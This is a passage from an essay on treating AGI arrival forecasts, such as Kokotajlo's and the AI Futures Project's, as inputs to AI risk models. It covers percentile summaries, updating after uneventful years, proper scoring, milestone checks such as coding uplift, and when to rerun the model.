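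Ord suggests an even plainer summary, in which a policymaker concludes that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms from now. This conveys the uncertainty well in conversation, but "no idea" can't be used in a formula, and Ord admits that the summary understates the information in the distribution.

Giving several percentiles also makes readers less likely to be misled by an odd movement in any one figure. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that Kokotajlo's mode had moved from 2027 to 2028, and that his chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. If the commenter copied the figures correctly, the mode moved later around the time the group described its timelines as slightly shorter overall.

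When the estimate comes from a computer model, the report should also explain how the modeller obtained the central date. Some programs display the date they get by setting every input to its median, which can differ a lot from the median of the simulated dates. Suppose AI has to pass through two stages, and each is independently equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. Setting both stages to their medians gives a total of 4 years, but the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is 7 years.

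### When time passes and nothing happens

Suppose January 2029 arrives and the expert-level system still doesn't exist. Kokotajlo's split by presidential term gave this a 72% chance. If the lack of an arrival is the only news, he should remove the 28% that belonged to the finished term and scale up the rest:

P(period | no arrival yet) = P(period) / 0.72.

| Period | Probability in March 2026 | Probability in January 2029 |
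|---|---|---|
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 18% |
| Later or never | 24% | 33% |

The new median is in early 2033. The median was about four years away in March 2026, and after nearly three uneventful years it is still about four years away. A right-skewed distribution can behave like this even when the forecaster updates correctly, though critics often mock forecasts that stay the same distance in the future, and are sometimes right to. It would be a mistake to keep 2030 as the median because the original report gave that date.

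An uneventful term also changes the expected risk, and the direction depends on the model. In the earlier example where safety research catches up, the risk falls from 16.6% to 7.4%, because the most dangerous period has passed. In the example where the number of developers grows, it rises from 15.8% to 20%.

How much should it damage Kokotajlo's credibility? Imagine a rival who gave the current term only a 5% chance. The rival's distribution made an uneventful term 95% likely and Kokotajlo's made it 72% likely, so the odds in favor of the rival should rise by a factor of

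0.95 / 0.72 ≈ 1.3.

Someone who initially trusted the two forecasters equally would now give the rival a weight of 57%. This is weak evidence for the rival and doesn't justify discarding Kokotajlo's distribution. If the system had arrived during the term, the odds would have shifted toward Kokotajlo by a factor of 5.6, raising his weight from 50% to 85%.

An uneventful term counts much more heavily against a confident forecast. If a third person had given the current term a 90% chance, an uneventful term would multiply the odds in favor of the rival over that person by 9.5. Newspapers that present *AI 2027* as a confident prediction therefore also exaggerate how much an uneventful 2027 would prove.

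The intervening years would also bring other evidence. If AI progress had visibly stalled by 2029, Kokotajlo should move more probability into the late tail than the calculation above does. The AI Futures Project said that its uncertainty should shrink on average over a year, but could grow if timelines started to look longer, because the remaining probability would spread over more years. In Kokotajlo's case, an uneventful term would move the late end of the 80% interval from the 90th percentile of his original curve to about the 93rd, which could be decades later on a long, flat tail.

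### Scoring the whole distribution

A forecast for a single deadline can do badly even when it nearly gets the date right, so Zhang and colleagues prefer a full cumulative probability curve. In their example, someone thinks an event is likely to happen by 7 July, and it happens on 14 July. The forecast counts as a failure because the event missed the deadline, although most people would call it close.

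One way to score such a curve is to choose several dates and add up the squared errors:

score = [F(t₁) − o₁]² + [F(t₂) − o₂]² + …,

where F(t) is the forecast chance of arrival by date t, and o is 1 if the system has arrived by then and 0 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better. The table uses the three inauguration dates of January 2029, 2033 and 2037. It compares Kokotajlo with the imaginary forecaster who was sure that the system would arrive between 2029 and 2031, and with a late forecaster who gave 5%, 20% and 35% for the three dates.

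| When the system arrives | Kokotajlo | Sure of 2029 to 2031 | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Later or never | 1.05 | 2.00 | 0.17 |

The two forecasters with the same median get very different scores. Kokotajlo's broad distribution is never the worst of the three, while the narrow one scores perfectly if it is right and badly otherwise. Forecasters also can't expect to gain by exaggerating under this rule. Someone who believes there is a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029 gets the best expected score by reporting 28%.

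The score is still of limited use to a risk modeller, because the full score comes after the decisions it might have informed. If the term is uneventful, Kokotajlo's penalty by January 2029 would be 0.08 and the late forecaster's almost zero, a difference too small to choose between them.

### Checking milestones along the way

An AGI forecast can be checked sooner if it includes predictions about earlier milestones. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticises Anthropic for leaving these out of its prediction. It gives powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, but gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. A more precise definition of powerful AI and a few intermediate predictions would have let outsiders see much earlier whether the forecast was on track.

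A milestone helps us choose between forecasts only if the forecasters disagree about how likely it is. Suppose someone with early timelines gives an 80% chance that AI will pass a certain test by next June, and someone with late timelines gives 60%. If AI passes by then, the odds in favor of the early forecaster rise by a factor of only 1.3. If the late forecaster had said 10%, they would rise by a factor of 8.

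The AI Futures Project's August update contains a prediction that people can check in this way. It concerns coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was about 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at an uplift of about 20. To get there, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

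log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. If he is right, uplift should be about 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June 2027, long before the milestone itself.

People disagree about the current uplift. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4. With the same doubling time, starting from 1.2 puts the automation of coding in spring 2029, and starting from 4 puts it in autumn 2027. Unless both sides agree on a measurement first, they could look at the same engineers in January and each claim that the evidence supported them.

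Forecasters also have to score the milestones that AI missed, not only those it reached. Zhang and colleagues report that an AI system matched the human benchmark on a set of Atari games in March 2020. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had put the 50% date for this at late 2033, and even those surveyed in late 2019 had said 2024. The 2016 group's overall record doesn't show the excessive caution that this example alone would suggest. Their forecasts implied that AI would reach about four milestones by the start of 2022, and it reached two, a difference within the range of chance.

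Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports on more recent forecasts, which its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for how long a software task AI could complete already looked clearly too conservative. The author had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. They came to think this had been proved wrong, but on closer inspection the result was more ambiguous. Even a forecast for the same year can be hard to score if its wording can be read in more than one way.

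Kokotajlo and his coauthors have graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*. In April 2026 they estimated that reality was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and in August about 70–90% as fast. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because they had dropped some expired predictions and changed how they estimated uplift. They calculate that at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would automate coding in mid 2027. Kokotajlo responded by moving his own forecast one month earlier, a sensibly small change.

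A single figure for pace also hides errors that matter to a risk model. The scenario was about right to put China six months behind the leading American company, as the group's latest estimate is seven months. But it had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid 2026, which doesn't seem to have happened, and it gave the leading company better security than the group thinks any company has today. A government-led race and weak security could both change the conditional risk without changing the arrival date.

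Forecasting milestones accurately doesn't establish that someone's AGI date is right. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between researchers' milestone forecasts and their forecasts for human-level AI, and Epoch AI found much the same when it scored forecasts for 2025. Sarma and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% requires. Someone could therefore predict the rise to 80% perfectly without knowing anything about the remaining 20%.

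Forecasters can use milestones to expose bad assumptions more easily than to prove a date. Kokotajlo's extrapolation to 2028, for example, fails if the doubling time for uplift is twelve months. A doubling time of five months would be consistent with the extrapolation but wouldn't prove the date, because coding could still be much easier to automate than the rest of what top experts do.

### Whether an input can be wrong

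Someone could object that calling an estimate a "model input" gives the modeller an excuse whatever happens. The modeller can claim to have been right to prepare if AI arrives early, and can say the estimate was only an input if it doesn't. With a distribution as broad as Kokotajlo's, hardly any arrival date would count as a mistake.

An input has to be accurate, and critics can challenge it before the outcome is known. Some challenged the original *AI 2027* timelines model within months. One reran its code assuming that AI could initially do only much shorter tasks, down to milliseconds long, and found that the early dates hardly moved. Lifland agreed that the model behaved unreasonably in such cases. Corrections to the model were one reason he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025.

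People can also check a modeller's inputs together. If someone publishes 80% intervals for twenty unrelated quantities, about four of the true values should fall outside them. If twelve do, the intervals are too narrow, even if no single miss would be enough to show it. Most inputs to an AI risk model are related, so checking twenty of them is a weaker test than checking twenty unrelated quantities, but it is still a stronger test than checking one arrival date.

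The objection is much stronger against conditional estimates. If governments slow AI development in 2027, nobody will ever learn whether the AI Futures Project's dates for development without a slowdown were accurate. Until August 2026, the group was also unclear about whether its dates assumed no slowdown. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed that there wouldn't be any. If AI had arrived later than predicted, the group could have blamed either the forecast or government action.

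The best protection is to write down in advance the condition, the probability that it holds, and the observations that would change the estimate. It also helps to have someone else do the checking. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential timeline models and compare their predictions with outcomes, because the same small teams usually build and judge the models.

The decision should be assessed separately from the estimate. A company's choice to build a safeguard because of a 28% chance that AI arrives early can be reasonable even if AI arrives late, just as buying home insurance can be reasonable even if the house never burns down. The choice was a mistake if the company ignored good evidence that the chance was 3%.

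### When to run the risk model again

Estimates of AI timelines change often, and not always in the same direction. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's distribution for the automation of remote work has moved later since 2023, while Ege Erdil's much later distribution has moved earlier. The movement is clearer over longer periods. The average Metaculus forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five within a five-year window. Kokotajlo's median moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by the end of 2020, so his revisions since *AI 2027* are small in comparison.

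Sarma and colleagues consider the choice between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence" compared with this long-run shift. But the choice matters to a company whose safeguard will be ready in January 2029, even if it may matter little to a government deciding whether to take AGI seriously.

Whether a revision matters depends on the decision threshold. If Kokotajlo's whole curve moved 18 months earlier, as his median did in April 2026, the chance of arrival before January 2029 would rise from 28% to roughly 45%. A company that builds the safeguard at any chance above 10% would build it either way, while one with a threshold of one third would build it only after the revision. Rerunning a model usually takes little work, so a modeller can do it after every substantial update, but abandoning a half-finished project is expensive. It makes sense to reconsider the project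 only when the new result is near or across the threshold.

Some changes to a forecast are a reason to rerun the risk model even if the median date stays the same. In August, the AI Futures Project changed its model to allow for the training that companies need to do before they can benefit from better software. This hardly affected its arrival dates, but it lowered the probability of very fast progress after coding is automated. That would lower the conditional risk in a model where people need time to respond to early failures. The group has also clarified that its dates assume full-speed development, which is another reason to rerun the risk model, at least for modellers who had treated the dates as unconditional.

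The estimate also needs updating as time passes, as the presidential-term example shows. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI might transform society in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project aims for quarterly updates, although its second-quarter update for 2026 came out in August. A modeller could adopt a similar schedule and add a run whenever an agreed milestone arrives unexpectedly early or fails to arrive on time.

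Each new version should record why the estimate changed. Kokotajlo changed his in April partly because METR's measurements showed AI's task length doubling faster than he had assumed. He also lowered the task length he thought full automation of coding would require, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. Someone who trusts METR's data but not Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6 could use the faster trend, keep the three-year requirement and run the risk model with a later date than his.
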